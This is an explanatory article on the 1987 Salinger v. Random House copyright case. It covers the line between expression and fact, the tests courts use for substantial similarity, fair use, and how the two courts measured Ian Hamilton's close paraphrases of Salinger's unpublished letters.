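# Salinger v. Random House (1987) and the copying of expressive text

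## What does copyright protect in a text, and how do courts detect copying?

*Salinger v. Random House* is a 1987 decision of the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The novelist J. D. Salinger had sued to stop a biography by the critic Ian Hamilton that quoted and closely paraphrased Salinger's unpublished letters. The trial judge declined to block the book, but the appeals court reversed that ruling and ordered a preliminary injunction, which stops publication before a full trial. Lawyers cite the decision for the point that rewording a text can be a form of copying, and for its strong protection of unpublished writing.

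In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), Judge Jon O. Newman treated the dispute as a question of fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. To decide whether Hamilton's copying was fair, the court had to work out how much of Salinger's writing Hamilton had taken, and that depends on which parts of a text copyright protects.

### Expression, facts and ideas

Copyright in a text covers the author's expression: the choice of words and images, the sequence of thoughts and the emphasis each one gets. It does not cover the facts the text reports or the ideas behind it. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas and concepts from protection, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that facts are unprotected too. Feist had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory. As Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw recounts in the Ninth Circuit tattoo case *Sedlik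 v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), the Supreme Court treated the names and numbers as raw facts that anyone may copy. A directory's selection and arrangement can be original enough to protect, but Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers was not.

Suppose a tenant writes to a friend: "The landlord climbed up for his rent again, wheezing like a kettle nobody has the heart to take off the stove. I hid behind the piano. He wants that too." A biographer may report that the tenant owed rent and hid from the landlord. Those are facts, and as Newman put it, a biographer who copies only facts "incurs no risk of an injunction". Suppose the biographer instead writes: "Once more the building's owner toiled upstairs to collect, whistling like a pot left too long on the boil; the tenant crouched behind the upright, on which he also had designs." Hardly any of the original words survive, but the comparison and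 the closing joke remain in their original order. This is a close paraphrase, which changes the words but follows the original's sequence of thoughts, images and emphasis.

The idea that a text can be copied even when its words are changed is much older than *Salinger*. Judges still quote Judge Learned Hand's (1930) explanation of it in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. The plaintiff had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl. Both fathers are furious, but they make peace over their grandchildren. Universal then released *The Cohens and The Kellys*, a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children also marry in secret. In the film, the fathers make peace when one of them honestly gives up a fortune that belongs to the other.

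Hand reasoned that copyright must protect more than the literal text, or "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". If a copier takes a block of the work, such as a scene or some dialogue, the court asks whether that part is substantial. The question is harder when the copier takes an abstract of the whole. A play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more and more of the incident, until only a bare statement of what it is about remains. Protection ends somewhere in this "series of abstractions", because otherwise playwrights could own their ideas. Hand had no formula for finding that point: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, he suggested, a close enough imitation of Malvolio might infringe, but merely including a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress would not.

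The playwright lost, although the case is a leading authority for protecting more than a text's exact words. Hand found that the two works shared only a quarrel between two fathers, their children's marriage, the birth of grandchildren and a reconciliation, which were too general for copyright to protect.

The same levels of abstraction apply to the tenant's letter. Without the exact wording, there is still a landlord who resembles a kettle and covets a piano. Without those images, a landlord came for the rent while the tenant hid. At the most general level, the tenant was poor. The close paraphrase copies the first of these levels, while the permissible report keeps only the second. A playwright, like the one in *Nichols*, invents the incidents, so a sufficiently detailed plot can itself be protected expression. But the incidents in a letter usually happened, so the writer owns only the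 telling. A letter therefore contains less that can be protected than a play of the same length, and separating its expression from fact is more delicate.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

A copyright plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of protected expression. The word "copying" covers two separate requirements here.

Actual copying means that the defendant drew on the plaintiff's work rather than creating the text independently. Two writers who produce the same sentence by chance do not infringe each other's copyright. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts may infer it from access to the original together with similarities between the works, as Justia notes in its summary of *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024), a Second Circuit case about an Ed Sheeran song. Similarities in unprotected material can also help show copying. For example, copyright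 does not protect dates, but if two histories contain the same wrong date, that is good evidence that one author used the other's book.

Substantial similarity is the further requirement that the copy resemble the original's protected expression closely enough to infringe. The Second Circuit sometimes also uses the term for the resemblance from which it infers actual copying. Many judges call that resemblance "probative similarity" to distinguish the two meanings.

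Courts often skip the question of actual copying when they think the plaintiff will lose on similarity anyway. Hand assumed that Universal had used the play. In *Brown v. Perdue*, a Second Circuit case about *The Da Vinci Code*, the side defending the novel conceded access to Perdue's books for the purposes of its motion. The appeal then depended on whether an average lay observer would find the novel substantially similar to the protectible expression in Perdue's earlier thriller, *Daughter of God*.

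### The observer tests

The Second Circuit's standard test relies on that lay observer. Bricker's *Copyright infringement and substantial similarity* states the question as whether an ordinary observer who had not set out to detect the differences between two works would be disposed to overlook them and regard the works' aesthetic appeal as the same. The weakness of this ordinary observer test is that two works can seem alike because of things no author owns, such as the storm, the reef and the list of the drowned in two accounts of the same shipwreck.

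For works that mix protected and unprotected elements, as nearly every text of any length must, the court therefore uses the more discerning observer test and looks for substantial similarity only in the protected elements. The Second Circuit (2025) applied this test when a writer named Lee claimed that the pilots of *Friends*, *Sex and the City* and two other series had copied Lee's work. The court excluded many of the alleged similarities, such as a group of friends living in a city and facing life's challenges, because they were general ideas.

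Judge McMahon (2026) applied the test at length in *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, a dispute over fantasy novels for teenagers. McMahon granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, to the author and publishers of the bestselling *Crave* series. Lynne Freeman, whose novel was unpublished, had shared a literary agent with the *Crave* author. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), McMahon read more than 6,000 pages of drafts and novels, then told the parties to file new motions on substantial similarity alone. For those motions, McMahon assumed both access and probative similarity. Both stories concern a teenage girl in Alaska who discovers her supernatural nature and falls for a paranormal boy. Experts on both sides agreed that many shared elements, including the "Chosen One" heroine and the love triangle, were stock features of the genre.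 McMahon set those aside and found that the characters, plot and tone differed too much for any reasonable jury to find infringement. For example, one heroine is part witch, part shapeshifter and part demon and cannot fly, while the other is a gargoyle and a witch who can fly.

Under the more discerning observer test, a judge who removes every unprotected element may have nothing left to compare, because individual words are unprotected too. The Second Circuit therefore also has judges consider the "total concept and overall feel" of the works, and an author's original selection and arrangement of common elements can be protected. The combination still has to be original. In the Sheeran case, as Justia recounts, the plaintiff relied on a four-chord progression combined with a syncopated rhythm, and the court found the combination too commonplace to protect. Federal judges in New York now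 apply the test to summaries written by AI systems as well.

Freeman also argued two other kinds of similarity, whose names recur in disputes about text. Fragmented literal similarity means that the defendant took exact pieces of the work without its overall structure, while comprehensive nonliteral similarity means that the defendant took the structure without the words. These correspond roughly to Hand's block and his abstract of the whole. Loeb & Loeb report that Freeman cited phrases like "things that go bump in the night" and "like a sack of potatoes" as copied fragments, and that McMahon held them too ordinary to protect. On structure, McMahon found that Freeman relied on factors that the more discerning observer test had already covered.

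Close paraphrase of a letter does not fit neatly into either category. The copier uses a limited passage, as with a fragment, but copies its sequence and imagery rather than its exact words. Detecting the paraphrase requires comparing the texts passage by passage. Searching only for matching strings of words will miss it, and comparing only the overall shape of a 200-page biography with that of a two-page letter may miss it too.

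### The Ninth Circuit's test

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, uses two tests for substantial similarity, and a plaintiff must pass both. Under the extrinsic test, the court filters out unprotected elements and compares the rest objectively, sometimes with expert help. Under the intrinsic test, the jury decides, without experts, whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works similar in "total concept and feel".

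That second half drew criticism in *Sedlik*. The tattoo artist Kat Von Drachenberg had traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis to make a tattoo stencil, and her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". Nobody disputed actual copying. The jury still found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph, and in January 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel felt bound to uphold the verdict. Two of its three judges wrote separately to criticise the intrinsic test. Wardlaw suggested abolishing it, since the statute does not protect concepts and a work's "feel" may come from elements nobody owns. Judge Anthony Johnstone added that the court had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the test.

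Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, then ordered a rehearing en banc, before a larger group of the court's judges, and vacated the panel opinion on 9 June. The opinion is no longer precedent, although its account of what a plaintiff must prove rests on older cases. Sedlik's counsel urged the judges to end the intrinsic test at the rehearing in late September, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The case appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. A replacement for the test may be hard to find. In Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*, law professor Goldman calls the similarity tests "just all vibes" and admits to not really knowing how to teach them.

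### Fair use and the burden of proof

A defendant who has copied protected expression can still win by showing fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act directs courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose of the use, with criticism, scholarship and research among the kinds of use that can be fair;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, including whether it is unpublished, a point the Supreme Court stressed in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985);
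- the amount and substantiality of the portion used;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work.

The plaintiff must prove ownership, actual copying and substantial similarity. Fair use is a defence, so the defendant must prove it. A defendant whose work is not substantially similar to the original needs no defence. In the *Sedlik* trial, Von Drachenberg conceded that four social media posts were substantially similar to the photograph, because they showed the photograph itself, and the jury found that they were fair use. The jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar, so Von Drachenberg did not need a fair use defence for it.

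The two stages overlap more than this sequence suggests. Hand, writing long before the present statute, treated them as one question: if the part taken was "substantial", it was therefore not a fair use. The present Act separates them, but its third fair use factor, the amount taken, repeats much of the first stage because courts count only protected expression. Newman held that this includes expression the copier paraphrases as well as quotes. A judge deciding fair use may therefore have to separate expression from fact passage by passage.

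### Who owns a letter

The writer of a letter owns the copyright, and the recipient owns the sheet of paper. Newman explains that the recipient may deposit the paper in a library and agree with the library on who can see it, but neither step gives anyone permission to print the text. That permission belongs to the writer, who also holds the right of first publication, which is the right to decide whether, when and how a work first appears. The common law protected unpublished letters until 1978, when the 1976 Copyright Act brought them under the federal statute and made the right of first publication subject to fair use.

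American courts had recognised the writer's copyright long before that. Newman cites *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography that copied extensively from George Washington's letters, as probably the first federal decision on the subject. The recipients of Salinger's letters, or their representatives, had donated them to the libraries of Harvard, Princeton and the University of Texas, but those gifts did not include the copyright.

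## What did Salinger's biographer take, and what did Salinger ask the court to do?

Ian Hamilton, a British poet and critic, found those letters only after he had started work on a biography of Salinger. Random House had published his biography of the poet Robert Lowell in 1982. It then paid him a $100,000 advance for the Salinger book, and the British publisher William Heinemann paid another £25,000. In July 1983 Hamilton wrote to Salinger asking for his help.

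Salinger had avoided publicity for about 30 years and had published nothing since 1965. Hamilton (1988), in *What Made Salinger So Mad?*, admitted that his request was "entirely disingenuous". He expected no answer and planned a book, partly comic, about a biographer chasing a man who refuses to be caught. He also sent form letters to about two dozen Salingers in the Manhattan telephone directory, and two of them reached the novelist's sister and son. This prompted Salinger to reply. He accused Hamilton of harassing his family, and wrote that he probably could not stop the book but could endure no more intrusions on his privacy. The trial judge, Pierre Leval (1986), in *Salinger v. Random House, Inc*, took the reply to mean that Salinger would regard any biography in his lifetime as an invasion of privacy.

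Hamilton went ahead, but told Salinger that the biography would stop at 1965 and that he would not bother Salinger's family and friends. He still allowed himself to write to people who had known Salinger in his publishing years, but no more than twice to anyone who did not answer.

### The letters and the library forms

Hamilton's research went poorly until he reached Princeton, whose library held the files of *Story* magazine. The magazine's editor, Whit Burnett, had taught Salinger in an evening class at Columbia in 1939, and the files included letters Salinger wrote to him over twenty years. The University of Texas held Salinger's letters to Elizabeth Murray, the sister of a school friend. Harvard held his letters to Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *Nichols* opinion on abstractions and had been Salinger's neighbour in New Hampshire. The letters in the case date from 1939 to 1961.

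The letters were a great find for a biographer because they showed where Salinger had been during the war years, when he wrote his early stories, and what he thought of them. In one, he told Burnett that Holden Caulfield was a portrait of himself when young. The University of Texas (2010) also describes Salinger taking on various personae in the letters it holds and sometimes signing them with the name of one of his characters. The letters therefore contained both facts that anyone could report and a good deal of comic writing that belonged to Salinger.

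Hamilton had to sign the libraries' standard forms before he could read the letters. At Princeton he agreed not to "copy, reproduce, circulate or publish" manuscripts without permission from the library and from the owner of the literary rights. The Harvard form required permission to publish the contents "or any excerpt therefrom", and the Texas form restricted quotation. He could not photocopy the letters at Texas, so he transcribed passages by hand.

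Hamilton later wrote that he signed because he would not otherwise have seen the letters, and that he doubted the forms had much legal weight. He suspected that fair use would let him quote a little, and that he could paraphrase if it did not. If he could do neither, he reasoned, there was no point in letting him read the letters.

Ian Hamilton got about thirty of the letters from Salinger's former British publisher, the firm of Hamish Hamilton. Salinger had written them to Hamish Hamilton himself and his editor, Roger Machell. The firm sent the originals, which Ian Hamilton thought were probably the only copies. Newman wrote that the biographer had found "most, if not all" of the letters in the three libraries, but by Ian Hamilton's own account this substantial group had never been in one. The library forms presumably did not govern these letters, so a claim based on the forms could not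 have covered everything he used.

### From quotation to paraphrase

Hamilton delivered the manuscript of *J. D. Salinger: A Writing Life* in September 1985. In May 1986 Random House sent galleys, which are early printed proofs, to reviewers and to companies that might buy publication rights. According to *Biografiends and the Law* (Atlas, 1987), sixty bound sets went to reviewers. The May galleys quoted at length from about 70 letters.

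Salinger obtained a set and learned from the footnotes that university libraries held letters he had sent. He then registered 79 letters with the US Copyright Office, a formality he needed to complete before he could sue. Registration does not create a copyright, although some newspapers reported that he had "later copyrighted" the letters. On 30 May his lawyers demanded that Random House hold the book back until Hamilton had removed all of Salinger's unpublished material.

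Random House and Hamilton asked the libraries for permission to quote, and the libraries refused. Hamilton then cut his quotations to at most ten words from most letters, and never more than a tenth of a letter. Leval put the remaining quotations at 200 to 300 words, or 0.8% to 2% of the letters' content. Hamilton removed every direct quotation from letters available only at the three libraries. He kept some from Princeton letters that had already appeared in Jack Sublette's 1984 bibliography of Salinger. Sublette had not obtained Princeton's permission either, and Salinger's lawyers soon demanded that Sublette and his publisher delete the material.

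Hamilton reworded most of the old quotations rather than removing them. For example, Salinger had imagined Charlie Chaplin "grey and nude" at home with his new wife Oona O'Neill, whom Salinger had once dated. In the revised text, Chaplin became "ancient and unclothed". In an affidavit that Atlas quotes, Salinger objected that Hamilton had made "a few cosmetic changes" to "the guts of what I wrote".

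Random House gave the revised proofs to Salinger's lawyers on 18 September. Leval calls this version the "September proofs" and Newman calls it the "October galleys". It is the only version on which either court ruled. Random House promised not to distribute the May version any further, so Leval treated the request to stop it as moot. Neither judge therefore had to decide whether the original version, which quoted Salinger openly, infringed.

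Salinger's side listed 59 passages in the revised book that quoted or closely paraphrased his letters. The passages drew on 44 letters: 20 to Burnett, 10 to Murray, 9 to Hamish Hamilton, 3 to Hand, and one each to Machell and Ernest Hemingway.

### The three claims

Salinger sued Hamilton and Random House in the federal trial court in Manhattan, on 3 October 1986 according to Newman. He asked for damages and an injunction against publication. None of his three claims was for invasion of privacy, although Leval thought that was the real injury. Leval wrote that Salinger was hurt by the publication of a biography he did not want, and that copyright law does not protect anyone from that.

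The main claim was copyright infringement. Leval refused to grant an injunction on that claim because he found that Hamilton had used little protected expression and that the use was fair. The appeals court disagreed on both points.

Salinger's second claim was unfair competition under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which also covers misleading statements about who made or approved a product. Hamilton often introduced his paraphrases with words like "Salinger said". Salinger argued that readers would think he had given interviews for the book and supported it. Leval found this implausible, since Salinger's refusal to talk to anyone was one of the book's main themes. Hamilton had described an interview that Salinger gave to two local schoolgirls in 1953 as the last he ever granted.

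Salinger also argued under the Lanham Act that the paraphrases distorted what he had written. Leval called this a "Catch-22" because a biographer would violate the Copyright Act by using Salinger's words and the Lanham Act by avoiding them. He did not rule out such a claim, but he saw no distortion serious enough to support one here. Salinger dropped the unfair competition claim on appeal, but Newman still counted the phrases against Hamilton when he weighed fair use.

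Salinger's third claim was breach of contract. He had not signed the library forms, but he argued that he was a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract between others because it was meant to benefit him. Leval answered that the forms existed to protect literary property, not to give a copyright owner "an arbitrary power to block legitimate non-infringing use". He added that the forms also protected the libraries, since researchers at Harvard agreed to cover the university's losses if a copyright owner sued it.

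Although the Harvard form mentions "any excerpt", Leval took that to mean any excerpt that infringes copyright. He reasoned that scholars sometimes cannot report an idea accurately without quoting a few words, so a total ban would force them into inaccurate paraphrase. He also answered more narrowly that the revised proofs contained no direct quotation from the Harvard or Texas letters, and that the Princeton form did not expressly forbid quotation. The weakness in his reading is that a researcher who promises not to "copy" or "publish" a manuscript might reasonably think the promise covers parts of it too. Even Leval said that Hamilton had given himself "a generous benefit of the doubt" when he quoted so much in the May galleys without permission.

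Salinger also relied on a letter in which Gerald Gunther, the custodian of Hand's papers at Harvard, set further conditions for Hamilton. Leval was not persuaded that this letter formed a separate contract. In any case, he read it as requiring permission only for "actual quotation", and the revised book did not quote Salinger's letters to Hand.

Leval held that Hamilton broke his agreements only if he infringed the copyright, so he rejected the contract claim once he found fair use. By the same logic, the claim should have revived when the appeals court found infringement. But Newman had already decided to grant the injunction on copyright grounds, and he did not rule on the library agreements. The case is therefore weak authority on whether a researcher who signs such a form gives up any right to quote, since only Leval, the trial judge, answered that question, in the researcher's favour.

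### The rulings

Leval issued a temporary restraining order on 3 October 1986 to keep the book off sale while both sides gathered evidence. Salinger had to come to Manhattan and answer lawyers' questions for six hours. On 5 November Leval denied the preliminary injunction. The book was already printed and awaiting distribution, and the *New York Times* magazine held an option to publish extracts first. Leval delayed the book's release for a week so that Salinger could appeal, and the appeals court then extended the delay until it had heard argument, as the Los Angeles Times' *Court Extends Stay on Salinger Book* reported.

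Three judges heard the appeal on 3 December. One of them, Walter Mansfield, died on 7 January 1987, and the court's rules allowed the other two, Newman and Roger Miner, to decide the case alone. On 29 January they reversed Leval and told him to bar publication of the biography "in its present form".

Formally, the ruling was preliminary. Salinger's lawyer, R. Andrew Boose, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Author Salinger Wins Court Fight to Block Unauthorized Biography* that a trial would be necessary if Random House persisted with the book. But both sides had already told Leval that a trial would add little or no significant evidence, so Random House had little reason to expect a trial to end differently.

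Random House asked the appeals court to reconsider. Newman and Miner refused on 4 May 1987 in a short unsigned opinion, the Second Circuit's *Salinger v. Random House, Inc* (1987), after studying Leval's own marked copy of the disputed passages. Random House and Hamilton then petitioned the Supreme Court, which declined to take the case, as Time's *Foul Weather for Fair Use* reports. Declining a case does not endorse the decision below, but it left the injunction in place.

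### The book Hamilton published instead

*J. D. Salinger: A Writing Life* was never published. Hamilton's working papers include proof copies of its New York and London editions and, according to the University of Pennsylvania Libraries catalogue, briefs and depositions from the lawsuit. The papers are at Princeton, where Hamilton had found the letters to Burnett.

Hamilton rewrote the biography the court had stopped, and Random House published the new book in 1988 as *In Search of J. D. Salinger*. He took out the quotations, added a chapter on the lawsuit and made himself a character, accompanied by a pushy alter ego who does the detective work. This was close to the comic pursuit he had planned in 1983. Gleue (2009), in *J.D. Salinger's Lawsuits and Censorship*, writes that the biography was "finally published" in 1988 with the letters paraphrased, which makes it sound like the same book.

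The injunction still allowed Hamilton to use what he had learned. In the new book he reports, for example, that Salinger wrote to Hemingway from a hospital in Nuremberg in 1945 and was under treatment that might have led to a psychiatric discharge. He describes the letter's tone as "boastful, flattering, facetious" but does not reproduce its jokes. Newman had said biographers remained free to do this.

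The novelist Julian Barnes, in the London Review of Books' *In Search of J.D. Salinger*, thought the restrictions had damaged the book. Hamilton could say only that Salinger's letter about entering Paris with the liberating army in 1944 was as ebullient as the official history of Salinger's regiment, which he then quoted. Barnes also complained that Hamilton calls the young Salinger "surly" and "boastful" on evidence the reader cannot check. Kirkus Reviews' *In Search of J.D. Salinger* rates the new version neither better nor worse than the banned one. The reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books' *One Hand Clapping* (2010) considers the new version an improvement, because the lawsuit revealed more of Salinger's character than the letters would have.

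The lawsuit also gave some of the letters a wider audience. Newman printed several passages in his opinion, including the whole Chaplin joke, and newspapers quoted them. Hamilton wondered in his new book whether he could now restore those passages, but according to Publishers Weekly's *In Search of J. D. Salinger* (1988), he could not. For a small fee, anyone could also read the 79 registered letters at the Copyright Office.

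## Why did two courts count the copying in the same passages so differently?

Both courts worked from the same list, which Salinger's lawyers had prepared at the request of the trial judge, Leval. It set the 59 disputed passages of Hamilton's revised book beside the parts of the letters they came from. Leval found about 30 small borrowings and called the copying "insignificant". Newman, writing for the appeals court, found that Hamilton had copied at least a tenth of almost every letter, and called this "a very substantial appropriation".

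The counts differed because Leval excluded the facts and ordinary phrases within an expressive passage, while Newman included them. Both judges held that a paraphrase can infringe, that anyone may use the facts and ideas in a letter, and that only protected expression counts towards the amount taken. Both also thought that Hamilton had copied the Chaplin joke and several others like it.

### Leval's count

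Leval began with facts, which he defined broadly to include where Salinger had been, whom he had met, and what he thought and felt. Hamilton could therefore report in his own words that Salinger resented critics who had never taken the risk of writing fiction, that his infatuations with girls did not last, or that he once planned to get rich in Hollywood. Hamilton was also free to use Salinger's opinions of Hemingway. Leval found that nearly every passage consisted mainly of facts or ideas like these.

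A passage made mostly of facts can still contain borrowed expression, so Leval then looked at the wording. He excluded words that Salinger had not written, such as a 1940 rejection letter from *Esquire* that Salinger had quoted, and phrases too ordinary for copyright to protect. He held that Hamilton could quote Salinger's statements that he could "never even put a Tinker-Toy together", that he missed his "little typewriter terribly" and that a certain work was "the religious book of the century".

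This left Salinger's own images and turns of phrase, which Leval counted whether Hamilton had quoted them or reworded them. Salinger wrote that he would not touch a novel he had long wanted to write until he could be "icy" about it, and that he was "getting colder and colder on it". Hamilton wrote "The iciness is deepening", which Leval counted as a borrowing. He also counted a joke about Salinger's dog, Benny. Salinger was working in army counter-intelligence in Germany just after the war, and he wrote that Benny rode on the running board of the car "pointing out Nazis for me to arrest". On Leval's approach, Hamilton could say that Salinger had a dog called Benny who went along for the ride. But Hamilton also used Salinger's invention by having Benny alert his owners to "any arrestable Nazis".

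Leval described the total in slightly different ways. In one place he counted about 30 letters from which Hamilton had taken "a few words" of protected material. In another he counted about 30 uses of "a word or a phrase or an image", and then fewer than 30. Letters and uses are different counts, since Hamilton could borrow from one letter several times. But Leval thought Hamilton had rarely taken more than a few protected words at a time, and had taken a complete sentence only "in the rarest case". He added that Hamilton would probably have won even without the fair use defence, because the infringement was too trivial to justify stopping a book.

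### Newman's count

When an appeals court reviews a ruling on a preliminary injunction, it asks whether the trial judge abused his discretion, such as by applying the wrong legal principle. It does not normally replace the judge's view of the evidence with its own. Newman therefore had to show that Leval had used the wrong standard, not just disagree with him about the passages.

Newman found the error in how Leval treated ordinary phrases. He accepted that a cliché often has no protection by itself, but said that a creative sequence containing one is still protected. Anyone may quote the cliché, but they may not quote or paraphrase the creative sequence that contains it.

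In the invented letter about the landlord, the tenant writes of hiding behind the piano and then says of the landlord, "He wants that too." Those four words are ordinary and report the fact that the landlord wants the piano, so a judge who sorts the letter piece by piece could reasonably mark them as unprotected. But the line is funny only because of where it comes in the letter. Someone who retells the episode in the same order and ends on the same point has taken the joke, even if none of the original words are left.

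Newman therefore started with the whole passage. He first asked whether it showed enough creativity in its "sequence of thoughts, choice of words, emphasis, and arrangement". The threshold was minimal, and almost all the passages that contained an ordinary phrase met it. He then asked how closely Hamilton had followed the original, much as other courts ask about substantial similarity. For every passage that met the threshold, he found that Hamilton had followed the original closely enough to infringe. Finally, he measured how much of each letter these passages made up.

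| | Leval | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| What he counted | Each borrowed word, phrase or image | Each creative passage as a whole |
| Facts and stock phrases in a passage | Left out | Counted with the text around them |
| Amount taken | About 30 instances | At least a third of 17 letters and at least a tenth of 42, out of 44 |
| Length of the borrowings | A few words, very rarely a full sentence | Paraphrases often longer than ten lines from one letter |

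The two sets of figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Newman acknowledged that his shares include some facts. If Salinger described his barracks and then made a joke that depended on the description, Newman would count both. He also did not say how long the letters were, so a third of one might be four lines or a page. Leval's figure of 0.8% to 2% covers only direct quotations, not paraphrases, so comparing his 2% with Newman's tenth does not show that Newman found five times as much copying.

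Newman wrote that Leval's remark about complete sentences was true only of direct quotations, and that the close paraphrases "frequently" exceeded ten lines from a single letter. Even excluding the facts, ten lines of close paraphrase could easily contain more than a few words' worth of Salinger's expression.

Newman also counted the pages of the biography that quoted or paraphrased the letters, which came to about 40 percent of its 192 pages. This is weaker evidence of how much expression Hamilton took, because a page counts even if it contains only one borrowed line. The figure also describes Hamilton's book, while the third fair use factor compares the amount taken with the original work. Newman used it to argue that the copied passages were an important part of the biography and "to a large extent" made it worth reading. Leval agreed that the passages improved the book, but he thought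 the letters were vital to it mostly because of the information they contained, which Salinger did not own.

Of the 59 passages, 24 contained some direct quotation and the other 35 contained only paraphrase. One passage had no known original. Hamilton's footnote cited a letter to Elizabeth Murray of 3 December 1941, but Salinger had not registered a letter with that date, and the text matched none of the Murray letters in the court record. Newman said this discrepancy did not affect the outcome, which seems right given the 58 other passages.

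### Where the idea of a protected sequence came from

Newman relied on two earlier Second Circuit cases, neither of which concerned letters. In *Nutt v. National Institute Incorporated for the Improvement of Memory* (1929), Manton ruled against a lecturer who had worked for a memory-training business and then started lecturing independently. The National Institute owned the copyright in the original lectures. In both courses, the lecturer first showed the audience that they could not memorise a list of words, then memorised it himself. The audience then learned fifteen key words by joining them into a story, and attached the day's errands to them.

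Nutt used the same key words and some of the same phrases as the Institute's lectures, but switched the order of two main topics, the key words and the remembering of names and faces. Manton held that the new order did not avoid infringement, because Nutt had copied the lectures' "association, presentation, and combination of the ideas and thought." He held that "paraphrasing or copying with evasion is an infringement" even when the two texts have almost no wording in common.

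*Nutt* supports Newman's general point, but it is an awkward authority for him. Nutt copied the plan of an entire course, while Newman applied the same phrase to a few lines of a letter. The decision is also generous to the copyright owner by later standards, because section 102(b) now excludes systems and methods as well as ideas, and much of what Nutt took was a method for remembering things. Manton did recognise a limit. He excused the Institute's lectures for sharing some ideas with an older memory course, because copyright protects the treatment of a subject and not the subject.

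The other case, *Wainwright Securities v. Wall Street Transcript* (1977), is closer to *Salinger*. A weekly newspaper had printed abstracts of a brokerage firm's research reports on companies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the litigation, *H.C. Wainwright & Co. v. Wall St. Transcript Corp*, the trial court accepted that nobody can own news. But it found that the newspaper had taken the most creative part of the reports, their analyses and predictions, without adding any analysis of its own. The appeals court agreed. Newman quoted its statement that copyright protects the way an author "structures his material and marshals facts" and the emphasis the author gives to particular developments.

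A broker's report, like a letter, consists mostly of things the writer did not invent. *Wainwright* therefore supports Newman on the main point in dispute, that an author can own the way facts are put together. *Wainwright* is less clear about where ideas begin. The same statement lists an author's "analysis or interpretation of events" as something copyright protects, but a prediction that a company's profits will fall is an idea that anyone may repeat. Three years later, in *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), the Second Circuit refused to protect a historian's theory about who had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*. A court that follows Newman still has to separate how a writer argues from what the writer concludes.

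### Chaplin, Willkie and the liberation of Paris

Newman's main example was the Chaplin joke, which Salinger sent to Burnett in 1943 because Oona O'Neill's marriage had distressed him. Hamilton's paraphrase follows the scene almost item by item:

| Salinger's letter | Hamilton's revised text |
|---|---|
| Chaplin is "grey and nude" | Chaplin is "ancient and unclothed" |
| He swings his thyroid by his "bamboo cane" | He waves a "walking stick" with one of his "vital organs" attached |
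| The thyroid is "like a dead rat" | The organ looks like "a lifeless rodent" |
| Oona is "applauding madly" | Oona "claps her hands in appreciation" |
| Her mother, in a bathing suit, brings cocktails | Her mother, in a bathing suit, "pours drinks" |
| Salinger is sorry for anyone so "young and lovely" | Salinger is sorry for Oona, who is too "youthful and exquisite" |

Hamilton left out some details, including the chest of drawers on which Chaplin squats and the colour of Oona's gown, but kept everything else in its original place. Apart from names and small connecting words, the two versions share little more than "sorry" and "bathing suit". Despite the omissions, Hamilton's version has about 90 words, while Salinger's has fewer than 70.

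Leval agreed that this was copying, and he listed Salinger's "bitter fantasy" of the Chaplins among the passages in which Hamilton had gone beyond reporting a fact. But he counted instances, so the whole scene is one image with the same weight as the remark about iciness. This is the clearest problem for his method, and his description of the borrowings as rarely more than a few protected words does not fit the scene. Newman's method counts the full length of the scene, including details like the applause that would not be protected on their own.

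Newman also suggested what Hamilton could have written instead. He could have reported that the marriage distressed Salinger, or that Salinger imagined how disastrous the couple's life together must be. Both versions are safe, but they omit another fact a biographer would want to report, that Salinger responded to the news with a cruel comic sketch. Hamilton could have written, "Salinger consoled himself by inventing a grotesque domestic evening in which the elderly comedian performs naked for his bride." This conveys the joke's subject and tone but leaves out most of its details. Newman would probably have allowed it, because it does not closely follow the original. But he gave no example between the bland report and the close paraphrase, and a nervous publisher might well have cut the detail about the comedian being naked.

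The joke about Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president in 1940, is much shorter. Salinger wrote that Willkie looked like "a guy who makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him". Hamilton changed the guy to a "fellow" and the scrapbook to "an album of his press cuttings". The original's words are all ordinary, and there is hardly any sequence to follow. Leval still held that Hamilton had copied it, because in practice he treated the image as a unit rather than breaking Salinger's writing into single words and declaring each one free to use.

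Newman reached the same result. The idea behind the joke is that Willkie was vain. At Hamilton's deposition, a sworn interview before trial, Salinger's lawyers asked him why he had not simply said so. He answered that this would have been "laborious, pedestrian". The answer hurt his case because he was in effect admitting that he had wanted Salinger's wit as well as Salinger's opinion.

In the third passage, Salinger described how warmly Parisians greeted the American troops who liberated the city in 1944. If the soldiers had stood on top of the jeep and "taken a leak", he wrote, the crowd would have exclaimed "What a charming custom!" In Hamilton's version, the soldiers are "conquerors" who might have "chosen to urinate from the roofs of their vehicles". The crowds' adoration of the Americans is a fact Hamilton could have found in any history of the liberation, but the absurd way of conveying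 it is Salinger's own. Both judges counted the passage as copying.

Newman mentioned the Paris joke mainly to show how badly Hamilton's rewording served Salinger. The paraphrase is stiff, and "conquerors" is an odd word for liberators. But neither judge's method of measuring copying depends on the quality of the paraphrase, so a clumsy one can copy as much as a good one.

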